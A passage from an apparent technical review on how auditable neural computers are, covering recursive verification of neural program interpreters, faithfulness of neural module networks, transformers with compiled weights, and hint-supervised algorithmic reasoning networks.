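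Sorting did not generalize as far. NPI learned bubble sort on arrays of up to 20 numbers and could sort arrays approaching 60. On arrays of about 60 or more, its pointers swept across the array for the wrong number of steps. Within a single sweep, the LSTM keeps the same hidden state, which the call log does not record. An auditor could see a miscount in the log after it happened but could not predict it from the correct logs for shorter arrays.

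### A proof by recursion

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) fixed this by changing the training traces and leaving the NPI design almost as it was. In the original traces, ADD loops over the columns, while in the new ones it handles one column, moves left and then calls itself. Each call starts with a blank hidden state, so it gets information about the finished columns only from the scratch pad. Each call also takes a limited number of steps, however long the numbers are.

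This makes a proof by induction possible. A recursive program has base cases, which it solves directly, and reduction rules, which turn a larger problem into a smaller one. If the network handles every base case and every reduction correctly, it solves problems of any size, for the same reason that a loop invariant holds for lists of any length. Let V be the set of all sequences of inputs that the controller can receive within one call, M the trained network and P the correct program. The statement to prove is:

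for every i in V, M(i) = P(i)

If the programs loop, V contains ever longer sequences and is infinite. Full recursion makes V finite, so one can check the statement by running tests. Making only part of the program recursive is not enough. Bubble sort needed three recursive calls, and a network with only one of them sorted 23% of three-number arrays and none of the eight-number arrays.

Cai and colleagues worked out which observations could occur at the start and end of each subprogram, and then found ordinary problems that between them produce every sequence in V:

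| Task | Traces in training | Problems that cover every case |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | 6 | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 | 1 array of 10 numbers |
| Bubble sort, modified | 3 | 1 array of 10 numbers |

Topological sort puts the nodes of a graph in an order that respects its arrows, and quicksort splits an array around one of its items and then sorts each part. The trained networks reproduced the correct program's trace on every problem in the last column, which proves that they work on all valid inputs. Tests of addition did not distinguish networks with recursion from those without it, since both added numbers of up to 5,000 digits without error, but the proof works only for the recursive one. In tests of quicksort, accuracy without recursion fell from 100% on seven numbers to 30% on 20 and zero on 70, while accuracy with recursion stayed at 100%.

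A single array can cover all of quicksort because the controller receives only the results of comparisons, such as whether one item is less than or equal to another. Code outside the network makes those comparisons. In the original bubble sort task, the controller received the digits themselves, which made V much larger, so Cai and colleagues verified a version that receives only comparison results. The proof therefore covers the controller's decisions and assumes that the fixed comparison and swap operations are correct.

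The proof also needed a great deal of supervision. Every training trace was complete and already contained the recursive calls, so the network did not discover recursion. Verification used the correct program again, first to work out V and then to check the network's traces. The guarantee fails if V leaves out a case that can occur. Someone also has to run the checks again after retraining. Cai and colleagues dropped an earlier version of quicksort because its base cases and reductions were too hard to work out, even though it worked just as well in tests. They also note that the method is infeasible for inputs such as images or speech, which could produce too many cases to check.

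*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) reduces the supervision required by replacing the traces with a list of programs to learn and a test for each one that checks whether it finished correctly. Such a test constrains a subprogram's result but not its steps. The trained systems worked much better when they used tree search at run time to explore possible sequences of calls before choosing one than when the network acted alone. An auditor of such a system would need to record the search as well as the calls.

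### Separating control from data

Cai and colleagues made verification easier by keeping the numbers away from the controller. Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2021), in *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers*, based the Neural Harvard Computer on the same separation, with one stream for data and one for control signals. Data modules receive the numbers or puzzle positions, operate on them and send out control signals. The controller and its memory interface receive only these signals and use them to choose where to read and write and which operation to apply.

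The machine has two memories with matching addresses, one for data and one for control information, and its heads use hard addressing. A read head can follow the order of writing, as in the DNC, but it can also stay where it is or move to the "parent" of its current cell, which is the cell the machine read just before writing the current one. A planner can use parent links to work back from a goal to the start of its search.

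Tanneberg and colleagues replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary method, which can train hard addressing. Each round creates many slightly altered copies of the weights, scores them, and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well. The score is the share of steps at which the machine applied the right operation to the right data. This feedback is coarser than what NPI receives, but someone must still know the correct steps in advance.

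The machine learned 11 algorithms: four for search and planning, four for retrieving sequences, and one each for addition, sorting and evaluating arithmetic expressions. Training went up to difficulty level 10 and tests up to level 1,000, where sorting a single list takes over a million steps. The researchers trained the machine 15 times on each algorithm. For seven of the algorithms, including all the search and planning ones, every run solved all the test problems at level 1,000. For the other four, the share of runs that did so was 93% for copying, 80% for addition, 80% for repeated copying and 73% for sorting. When the researchers replaced the control modules with a DNC, every run could copy sequences at level 10, but none could at level 100.

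The logs of memory locations, read modes and operations are easy to follow. In sorting, the machine goes through the list repeatedly and outputs the smallest remaining item each time. But the logs don't show the likely cause of the imperfect runs. After reading a cell, the machine may update the control vector in it, and Tanneberg and colleagues suggest that in some runs it learned to change this vector slightly when it should have left it alone. These changes are harmless on short sequences but accumulate on long ones. A log of exact addresses is therefore incomplete if the cells contain vectors that can drift.

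The split also lets people reuse the control part with different data modules. The sorting procedure learned on binary numbers worked on decimal numbers, and a planner learned on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, solved sliding-tile puzzles and a robot stacking task. The new data modules have to be almost perfect, though. Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2019), in *Learning Algorithmic Solutions to Symbolic Planning Tasks with a Neural Computer Architecture*, describe an earlier version with trained data modules and note that a module with 99% accuracy per step would complete only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6% of 100-step runs without an error.

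### Whether a module does what its name says

In the Neural Random-Access Machine, the module named MIN reliably computes a minimum because a programmer wrote its code. Anyone can test that code separately, and the result holds wherever the controller uses the module. Networks whose weights are compiled from a program can offer similar assurance. A learned module's name describes only what its designers intended it to do. If training rewards only the final answer, the module may learn to do anything that helps produce that answer.

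Neural module networks show how far names and behaviour can diverge. They turn a question or statement into a program made of learned modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program checks whether the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

An object detector first proposes boxes in the image. The find module should give a high probability to each box that contains a dog, and filter should keep only the boxes with black dogs. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did this. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers gave the networks the correct programs, so errors in writing a program would not affect the result.

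They scored each example by F1, which combines precision (how many of the selected boxes were right) with recall (how many of the right boxes the module selected). A box counted as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as right if it overlapped sufficiently with an annotated one. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector's boxes did not always fit the annotations. These were the results:

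| Network | Answer accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting network | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counting network, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counting network, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counting network, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network that gave the best answers had the least faithful modules. Its counting module received the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it could do the work of the find and filter modules itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet the count module returned the correct number, three. The two simpler counting methods receive no visual features, so the earlier modules have to do more of the work.

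Another leak came from the language model that encodes the text. It gives each word a vector that also reflects the surrounding words, so the vector for "car" in "red car" can include information about the colour. The find module may then select only red cars, leaving no others for filter to remove. Subramanian and colleagues blocked this by removing the other words before encoding. They also pretrained find and filter on a different set of images with known correct outputs. Together, the two changes raised F1 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with the flexible version.

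For questions about written passages, each module assigns probabilities to the words. Faithfulness was measured as −Σ log p, where p is the probability on each correct span of words, so lower is better. Extra training on the expected outputs of some modules improved this score from 11.2 to 6.5 and left answer quality almost unchanged. The extra training also helped the network answer new kinds of question. When the network was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", the extra supervision raised its answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. The image networks showed no such benefit, and the least faithful one tended to generalise best.

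A low score may mean that a module is doing a different job or that it is doing its named job badly, and the measure does not separate the two. In the best image network, the find module scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which may be hard to recognise. A high score also does not prove that later modules use the output, which only an intervention could show.

A year later, in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) improved faithfulness without labels for module outputs. To answer "Who kicked the longest field goal?", the program should find all the field goals and then pick the longest, but the find module often went straight to the longest one. Gupta and colleagues added questions such as "What were the field goals?" and penalised the network if the find module gave different outputs for the same phrase. On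 their test set, the measure of unfaithfulness fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5.

The network could still avoid the penalty if there were too few pairs. In a smaller experiment, adding pairs for just "longest" and counting questions reduced unfaithfulness only slightly, from 110.4 to 99.2, because `find` could return the longest goal for both versions of a question. Adding pairs for "shortest" questions as well reduced it to 25.9. No single goal is both the longest and the shortest, so the easiest consistent output is the full set of goals.

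Supervising modules directly is simpler where labels exist. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) trains modules towards their expected intermediate outputs, but notes that these are not available for every module. According to the review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), restricting what modules can do also makes them more faithful, but lowers their capacity. The review describes an otherwise faithful network in which one module became a preprocessing step and never did the job it was named for.

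Some newer systems combine modules that were already built for specific tasks. A language model writes a program that calls existing vision models, for example to locate a laptop and then answer whether it is plastic. A log of these steps can show which one went wrong. In one case in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), the program was right, but the vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for a laptop that was plastic. Most errors in that study came from the vision models and very few from the programs. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58% of errors to program logic, but the two studies examined different sets of errors, so the difference alone does not show that programs have improved.

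In other systems, the operations have no names for an auditor to check. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a network that learns its own basic instructions and runs them one at a time, updating a program state as it goes. An auditor can see the sequence of updates but would have to work out what each instruction does to understand it.

The names of learned components can also mislead when the reasoning is fixed code. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network reports whether each is present, but it is trained only on whether the car stops correctly. The network can report a red light whenever it detects either one, and the car will still stop when it should. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts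 in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied, the constraints cannot distinguish them.

The error becomes dangerous if the rule changes. Suppose the car may pass a red light in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians. The network still reports pedestrians as a red light, so the car drives on. Marconato and colleagues point out that formal verification can miss this error. A proof that the car stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian does not cover a pedestrian that the network reports as a red light.

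## Neural computers whose weights are compiled, not trained

A compiler can calculate the weights of a whole network, including its controller, from a program. The resulting network can be as reliable as a hand-written module. An auditor doesn't have to guess which algorithm it runs, but someone has to know the algorithm beforehand.

### From lines of code to rows of weights

Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, built a machine much like the Neural Random-Access Machine, with an extra register for the number of the current line of code. The controller receives only this line number and chooses which instruction to run, which two registers supply the inputs, and which register stores the result.

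The controller consists of four weight matrices, one for each choice. Let I be a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the current line. Multiplying a matrix by I then picks out the weights that belong to that line, so compiling a program amounts to filling in a table. One of the programs finds the k-th item of a linked list, where each item comes with the address of the next. Three of its ten lines look like this:

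| Line | Effect | Instruction | First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Subtract 1 from register 5 | DEC | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | If register 5 holds 0, jump to the line given in register 1 | JEZ | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | Add 1 to register 6 | INC | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Register 7 is a dummy for inputs and outputs that the program doesn't need. For line 3, the compiler puts a 1 under DEC in the instruction matrix, a 1 under register 5 in the first-input matrix, and so on.

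An auditor can reverse this process and recover the program from the weights, line by line. The controller has no memory of its own, so the cells, the registers and the line number determine everything that happens next. Bunel and colleagues compiled programs for the tasks that Kurach and colleagues had used, and the resulting networks solved them exactly for any input sequence. Training on the hardest of these tasks had usually failed.

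### The Modular Neural Computer

Leon's Modular Neural Computer, from March 2026, uses computed weights in a machine with separate modules. Each memory cell holds a single number. At each step the controller produces a one-hot gate, a list of zeros with one 1, which switches on exactly one module. The inactive modules output zero, so the sum of all the outputs equals the active module's output.

A ReLU network can do this kind of switching exactly. Suppose a module's result y lies between 0 and some limit B, and its gate g is 0 or 1. Then ReLU(y − B(1 − g)) equals y when g = 1 and 0 when g = 0. Taking the smaller of two numbers is exact too, because min(m, x) = m − ReLU(m − x). Here is a minimum search on the list (5, 3, 8, 2) in this style, with descriptive names for the modules:

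| Step | Index | Active module | Running minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Copy the first item | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | Keep the smaller | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Keep the smaller | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Keep the smaller | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | Stop | 2 |

As with the ordinary minimum program, the invariant is that after step i, for i up to the length of the list, the running minimum equals the smallest of the first i items. When the index passes the end of the list, the machine stops with the right answer. Because the machine is a neural network, the proof also requires that exactly one gate is on, each module computes its function exactly, and each read returns the content of a single cell.

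The last of these depends on the addressing, which uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.0001. A softmax is the exponential formula behind the Neural Turing Machine's content lookup, and dividing scores by this temperature is equivalent to using a key strength of 10,000. The arithmetic doesn't support Leon's description of a fractional address as interpolating between neighbouring cells. Address 2.4 gives cell 2 a score of 0.6 and cell 3 a score of 0.4. The ratio of their weights is exp(0.2/0.0001) = exp(2000), so cell 3 receives about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ of the weight, which a computer rounds to zero, and the read returns only the content of cell 2. A 60:40 split between the two cells would require a temperature of about 0.49.

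This helps an auditor because the machine in effect rounds each address to the nearest whole number, so a small error does no harm. Only an address within about 0.0002 of a halfway point, such as 2.5, would give both neighbouring whole numbers more than 1% of the weight.

The sorting program takes n(n + 1)/2 steps for n numbers, which is 10 steps for four numbers and 5,050 for 100. Like the minimum search, it works on lists of different lengths with the same weights. Leon's third example is much narrower because its weights encode a single problem with seven states. It runs A*, a search method that always extends the path with the lowest sum of the length so far and an estimate of the length remaining. The example shows that the machine can carry out the steps of A*, but it is not a general route finder. A different map would need new weights, and a proof about the existing weights covers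 only this one problem.

### Compilers for studying transformers

Transformers have no separate memory or named modules, but a compiler can give them an equally clear layout. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs into the weights of a nearly standard transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation selects which positions each position attends to, and another averages the values found there. The compiler turns these two operations into attention layers, and calculations at a single position into the small feedforward networks between those layers.

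The compiled sorting program for distinct numbers works differently from Leon's. Each position counts how many numbers in the list are smaller than its own. For the list 5, 3, 8, 2, the counts are 2, 1, 3 and 0. These are the numbers' places in the sorted list, starting from 0, and a second attention layer moves each number to its place. Two attention layers are enough for any list up to the compiler's maximum length. The compiler needs to know that length and the vocabulary in advance because it lists every value a variable can take.

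Tracr gives each program variable its own coordinates in the vector that passes between layers, so an auditor with the compiler's labels can read every variable directly. For example, in a network that computes the share of earlier letters that are "x", the vector has 14 coordinates. One records whether the current letter is "x", and another holds the running share.

RASP programs have no loops. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, added them by compiling to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. One of their programs determines whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. In each layer, one more position combines its bit with the result on its left:

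| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final 0 means the number of 1s is even. A list of N bits needs N − 1 layers. A similar program adds two numbers in N + 2 layers, where N is the number of digits in the longer number. Its compiled network made no errors on a sample of numbers with up to 50 digits.

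ALTA also stores each layer's calculations as a set of if-then rules, which an auditor can read one at a time, whereas Tracr builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. Rules can be much more compact for larger programs. Shaw and colleagues compiled a program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the rules fit into fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

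### A processor made of transformer layers

In all these designs, changing the algorithm means changing the weights. An alternative is to compile an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, into the weights. The weights then act as a processor, and the program to run is part of the input.

Giannou and colleagues took this approach in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023). Their transformer feeds its output back in as its next input and interprets a variant of SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. Given two cells and a line number, the instruction subtracts the first cell's content from the second's and jumps to that line if the result is zero or less. With unlimited memory, SUBLEQ can express any computation, but adding a to b takes three instructions and a spare cell that starts at 0. The first instruction subtracts a from the spare cell, the second subtracts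 the spare cell from b, and the third subtracts the spare cell from itself to reset it. A log of the run is exact but tedious to follow. Lindner and colleagues describe the work as purely theoretical, though Shaw and colleagues later used ALTA to write an interpreter for a less restricted version of SUBLEQ.

Loom, a looped transformer published in April 2026, has 22 instructions and 4.7 million parameters, all of them calculated. Eight layers carry out one cycle, and the machine repeats the cycle for each instruction:

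- **Fetch:** copy the current instruction from the program.
- **Decode:** work out which operation it requires and which cells it uses.
- **Execute:** carry out the operation.
- **Write:** store the result.
- **Branch:** set the position of the next instruction.

The state tensor, the grid of numbers that passes through the layers, holds the program, the data and the current position in the program. Loom represents bits as +1 and −1, and its last layer rounds every value back to +1 or −1.

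Snapping prevents small copying errors from building up. Suppose that copying a bit puts 0.999 of the attention on the right cell and 0.001 on a cell that holds −1. A bit of +1 becomes 0.998 after one copy. Without snapping, repeated copying would turn the bit negative after 693 copies. With snapping, the value returns to 1 after each copy. Tanneberg and colleagues suspected that uncorrected drift of this kind caused their trained machine to fail on some long sequences.

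Because the weights are the same for every program, an auditor can check them once, as a chip designer checks a processor. To know what the machine will do in a particular run, the auditor also has to read the program in the state tensor. If the program can change its own instructions, the auditor has to read it again during the run.

In a March 2026 post, the AI company Percepta described another interpreter. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers execute and that compilers can produce from languages such as C. WebAssembly is more familiar to auditors than SUBLEQ, since programmers already have tools for inspecting WebAssembly code.

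### Why not run the program?

One objection to compiled networks is that the readable part is the source program, which anyone who has it could run faster on an ordinary processor. Using the network also means checking whether its weights match the program. Shaw and colleagues, for instance, promise a match only up to the limits of numerical approximation, because attention has to imitate an all-or-nothing choice.

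The objection is sound if the only goal is to sort a list. Supporters of compiled networks defend them for other purposes, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

 Supporters of compiled networks defend them for other purposes, and the evidence for these varies a good deal.

The best-supported use of compiled networks is to test interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a trained network is doing. Researchers know the algorithm inside a compiled network, so they can check whether a tool's answer is right. They can't do this for most trained networks, whose true algorithms are unknown. Lindner and colleagues regard passing such a test as a minimum requirement for a tool, since nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

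Raw compiled weights are poor test material, though, because most of the weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and a tool tuned on them may fail on ordinary networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 new transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them taken from Tracr programs. The training repeatedly copies a component's activations from one run into another and rewards the network for responding as the compiled original would. This alone would still let components outside the circuit help compute the answer, so the researchers also swapped those components' activations and penalised any change in the answer.

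The benchmark then revealed a difference between two tools that had done about equally well in earlier comparisons. ACDC intervenes on a network's connections to find out which ones matter, while Subnetwork Probing uses gradients to find the parts a network needs. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A gradient method called edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but an improved version did about as well as ACDC. The networks had unusually small gradients, which may have put some of the gradient methods at a disadvantage.

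Each of these networks is very small and performs one task. Gupta and colleagues also found that setting components outside the circuit to zero affected the answers, although replacing their values with those from other runs did not. The known circuits may therefore be slightly incomplete, but many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) raises the broader concern that such test beds do not process natural language, and proposes using a language model trained to be interpretable as a reference instead.

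Compiled weights can also show whether a network fails because it cannot represent an algorithm or because training does not find it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used logic puzzles in which the task is to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, such as "If smart, evil". They set the weights of BERT, a 12-layer language model, by hand. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies the rules once more to the facts proved so far. This network solved every puzzle that needs up to ten steps.

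Trained BERT models of the same size scored almost as well on puzzles like those in training. But on puzzles from the same family generated by a different method, their accuracy on six-step puzzles fell from 95.5% to 57.3%. The trained models were partly relying on statistics such as the number of rules, since a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Lack of capacity can't explain the drop, because a model of the same size can solve these puzzles with hand-set weights.

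Compiled programs could also serve as exact components inside learned models. In *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) attached a small register machine with compiled programs to LLaMA 3.2, an open language model. They froze the programs and trained the rest of the model to choose a program and supply its inputs. With a calculator for numbers below 128, the model learned to do both perfectly within nine passes through the training data.

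The combined system did much worse at sorting. It sorted only 36.5% of eight-letter strings and 33.4% of twelve-letter strings, even though the library contained a correct insertion sort. Saldyt and Kambhampati mainly blame the step that turns text into inputs, because the model receives text in chunks that may contain several letters. They also note that the sort often runs for hundreds of instructions, which amplifies numerical errors. An exact component guarantees the right output only for the inputs it receives, so an auditor would still have to check the learned part.

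*WeightCode* (2026) describes a different way to add a component. A language model writes a program that measures a network, selects units and calculates a change to the weights. People can save this program and run it on another network, where it takes new measurements and calculates a new change. An auditor can read the program to see how the change was made, although the rest of the network is still an ordinary trained one.

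The last defence of compiled networks is that gradients can pass through them, but not through ordinary code. In the LLaMA experiments, this let the researchers train on final answers without labelling the correct program or inputs. The calculator result supports this argument, but the sorting result shows its limits. The gradients were usable but unreliable in a smaller test with a program for Fibonacci-style sums. Accuracy was 93% at a depth of three calls, 46% at four and 99.8% at five, though more training data raised the result at four to 89%.

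Using gradients also makes the system harder to audit. During training, it runs every program in the library and mixes the results according to learned weights, so a log that names only the top choice may be incomplete. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest replacing an easily learned calculator after training with a more general one, or even a conventional one. If the replacement is conventional, the objection largely holds, because the compiled version helps during training but ordinary code does the final job.

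### What further training does to compiled weights

Compiled weights lose their guarantee if training changes them. Training tends to change them less when they favor one choice more strongly. Suppose a softmax chooses among ten instructions, and the correct one has a score of 20 while the rest have 0. The correct instruction then has all but about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the probability, and the slope that gradient descent would follow is about as small. With a score of 3, the probability is 0.69 and the slope is about 0.21. Bunel and colleagues found that exactly compiled weights did not change in training, so they started from blurred versions in which the correct choice was the most likely one but not nearly certain.

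Their aim was to make programs faster on data with some regularity, such as an array request that always asks for the same position. These are the average numbers of steps for the compiled program, the best trained version and the researchers' own best solution:

| Task | Compiled | Trained | Best by hand | Runs that found a faster program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an array item | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
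| Swap two items | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Add 1 to every item | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort an array | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

For the first two tasks, the researchers could always read an exact program back from the trained weights. The program for reading an array item had stored the usual address as a constant, so it no longer worked for other positions. Some of the linked-list programs still worked for any k, while others were correct only for the values in the data.

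When adding 1 to every item, the trained network ran faster than the best hand-written program by spreading a single write across several memory cells, which no ordinary program can do. Its confidence in the answer was about 0.9 instead of 1. Nobody could turn these weights back into an equally fast program, so training had removed the property that made the compiled machine easy to audit.

Training can also damage a correct network without making it faster. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled two graph algorithms into graph neural networks and then trained the networks further. Average accuracy fell from 100% to about 81% for one and 82% for the other. The results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs, depending on the order of the training data, and the best run stayed at 100%. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that further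 training moved hand-set logic weights away from the correct solution.

A theorem by Shaw and colleagues explains part of this. It concerns the feedforward weights when training rewards the correct output at each layer and penalises large weights. If the training data require every rule in the program and every condition in each rule, any small change to a single compiled weight increases the loss. This no longer holds if some rule is unnecessary. For example, one of their programs counts the 1s in a list and has a separate rule for each possible count. Training lists of at most 20 bits never use the rules for counts above 20, so the network could lose those rules and still score perfectly in training.

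Even training that preserves accuracy can change a compiled network's internal steps. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into a smaller vector space. They froze the original weights and trained only the matrix that maps between the two spaces, penalizing differences from the original outputs at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals was only about 0.8. The compiled network had used a separate coordinate for each target position, but the compressed one apparently stored each number's target position as a single value, so an auditor who relied on the compiler's labels would have misread it.

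Freezing the compiled part, as in the LLaMA experiments, avoids these changes. For data that don't quite fit the assumptions behind a hand-built network, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes starting from the interpretable weights and limiting how far training can move them. A tighter limit gives a stronger bound on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The bound covers only performance, so an auditor would still have to test whether the adjusted network follows the original steps.

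## Training a network to report its intermediate states

Unlike a compiled network, a trained network doesn't come with a program that an auditor can check it against. But if its designers know which algorithm they want it to execute, they can run that algorithm, record its states and train the network to predict them. Researchers who use the CLRS benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms call these recorded states hints.

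### Encode, process, decode

In the benchmark's standard design, an encoder turns the input and the current hint into vectors, a processor performs one step of computation on them, and a decoder predicts the next hint. The network repeats this cycle with the same weights. At the last step, another decoder produces the answer.

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, describe a processor in which every node sends a message to every other node. At each step, node i goes through three calculations:

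z(i) = [x(i), h⁻(i)]

m(i) = maxⱼ f(z(i), z(j), e(i, j), g)

h(i) = r(z(i), m(i))

x(i) encodes the node's input and hint, and h⁻(i) is its hidden vector from the previous step. The brackets join the two end to end. The vector e(i, j) describes the edge between two nodes, the vector g describes the whole graph, and f and r are small learned networks.

For sorting, the hint includes the pointer from each item to the one before it. The first item points to itself. Insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4 gives these pointers:

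| Current order | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The full hint also marks the item the algorithm has just inserted and its current position in the list. The decoder predicts the pointers by scoring every pair of items and picking the highest-scoring target for each item.

Training adds the error in the answer to the errors in the hints:

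L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

For a pointer, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct target. The error is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 0.69 when p = 0.5. Ibarz and colleagues average the hint errors over the steps instead of summing them, so the hints don't count for more in longer runs.

The network uses its own predicted hints as inputs to the next step. In the original benchmark, training replaced these predictions with the correct hints half the time, a method called teacher forcing. This made training more stable, but the network doesn't have the correct hints when it runs on its own. Ibarz and colleagues stabilised training in other ways and dropped teacher forcing. With several further changes, the average score of networks trained on at most 16 items and tested on 64 rose from 50.8% to 74.1%.

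One of these changes was to pass on soft hints during training, such as a pointer that puts 0.7 on one item and 0.3 on another. If the finished network also passes on soft hints, a log of only the top pointers is incomplete, as is a log of only the top addresses in a soft memory.

An auditor should be able to read the decoded hints as an execution trace, without training a separate classifier like the one Graves and colleagues used for the DNC's memory. The auditor can also compare each hint with the reference algorithm's state at the same step.

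However, the loss doesn't require the answer to depend on the hints. The output decoder takes the hidden vectors h as input, not the decoded hints. A network can therefore learn one method for producing the answer and another for predicting the hints.

### A sorting network that finishes early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found signs of a shortcut in the benchmark's baseline network for insertion sort. They ran it on 64 sequences of 16 numbers and decoded an answer from its intermediate states. The decoded list was correctly sorted for 13 sequences at step 3 and for 32 at step 4, while the reference algorithm never finished before step 14. Hint accuracy stayed low, so the network was reaching the right order without reproducing the states it was supposed to report.

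A graph network can reach the answer in far fewer steps than insertion sort. In the sorted list, the item before any number is the largest number smaller than it. For 5, 2, 4, this means 5 should point to 4, and 4 should point to 2. Since every node can receive messages from all the others and keep the largest, one round can in principle find every pointer. The early answers are consistent with a shortcut of this kind, but they don't show exactly which one the network uses.

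Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution against reading too much into the results of applying the output decoder before the final step. The decoder is trained only on final states, so its results on earlier states may be unreliable. If it fails to produce a sorted list at step 2, for example, the network may still have computed the order. Successes are stronger evidence, because a decoder is unlikely to put 16 numbers in the right order unless the hidden vectors contain most of that order. Mylonas and Spyropoulos propose a network with discrete states as a remedy.

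Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) found a similar separation between hints and answers in an earlier experiment, reported in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*. They trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints, tested them on 64 items, and counted how many predicted pointers matched the network's final answer after each step. Without hints, almost all matched within the first few steps. With hints, the updates kept some of insertion sort's sequential order, but the network had trouble relating its intermediate pointers to its final ones. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may treat the hint sequence as a separate task.

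### Hidden history

Even accurate hints may leave out part of the network's state. In CLRS, each hint contains everything the algorithm needs for its next step, but the processor also receives the hidden vector h⁻, which can carry information from any earlier step.

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed this vector from the processor's input and called the result ForgetNet. Everything that one step passes to the next then has to go through the predicted hints. Scores improved on 23 of the 30 algorithms, with these among the largest changes in either direction:

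| Algorithm | With hidden history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| Bubble sort | 61.9% | 75.1% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% |

Depth-first search follows one path through a graph as far as it can before backing up, and Floyd–Warshall finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. The gains suggest that the hidden history often did more harm than good on inputs longer than those in training.

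A plausible explanation for the losses is that the network predicts hints poorly early in training, and without the hidden vector, each step has only those hints to build on. Bohde and colleagues therefore made a second version with a gate, which multiplies the hidden vector by numbers between 0 and 1, and a penalty for leaving the gate open. On Floyd–Warshall, the gated network used the hidden vector early in training and had almost stopped using it by the end. This version beat the baseline on all 30 algorithms and averaged 82.9%, compared with 79.0% for ForgetNet.

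ForgetNet's state is simpler to audit because the input and the predicted hints together determine each step. But every step receives the original input again, so the last step of a sorting run could in principle sort the numbers without using the hints. A complete record therefore does not prove that the network follows the recorded steps.

### Better scores without hints

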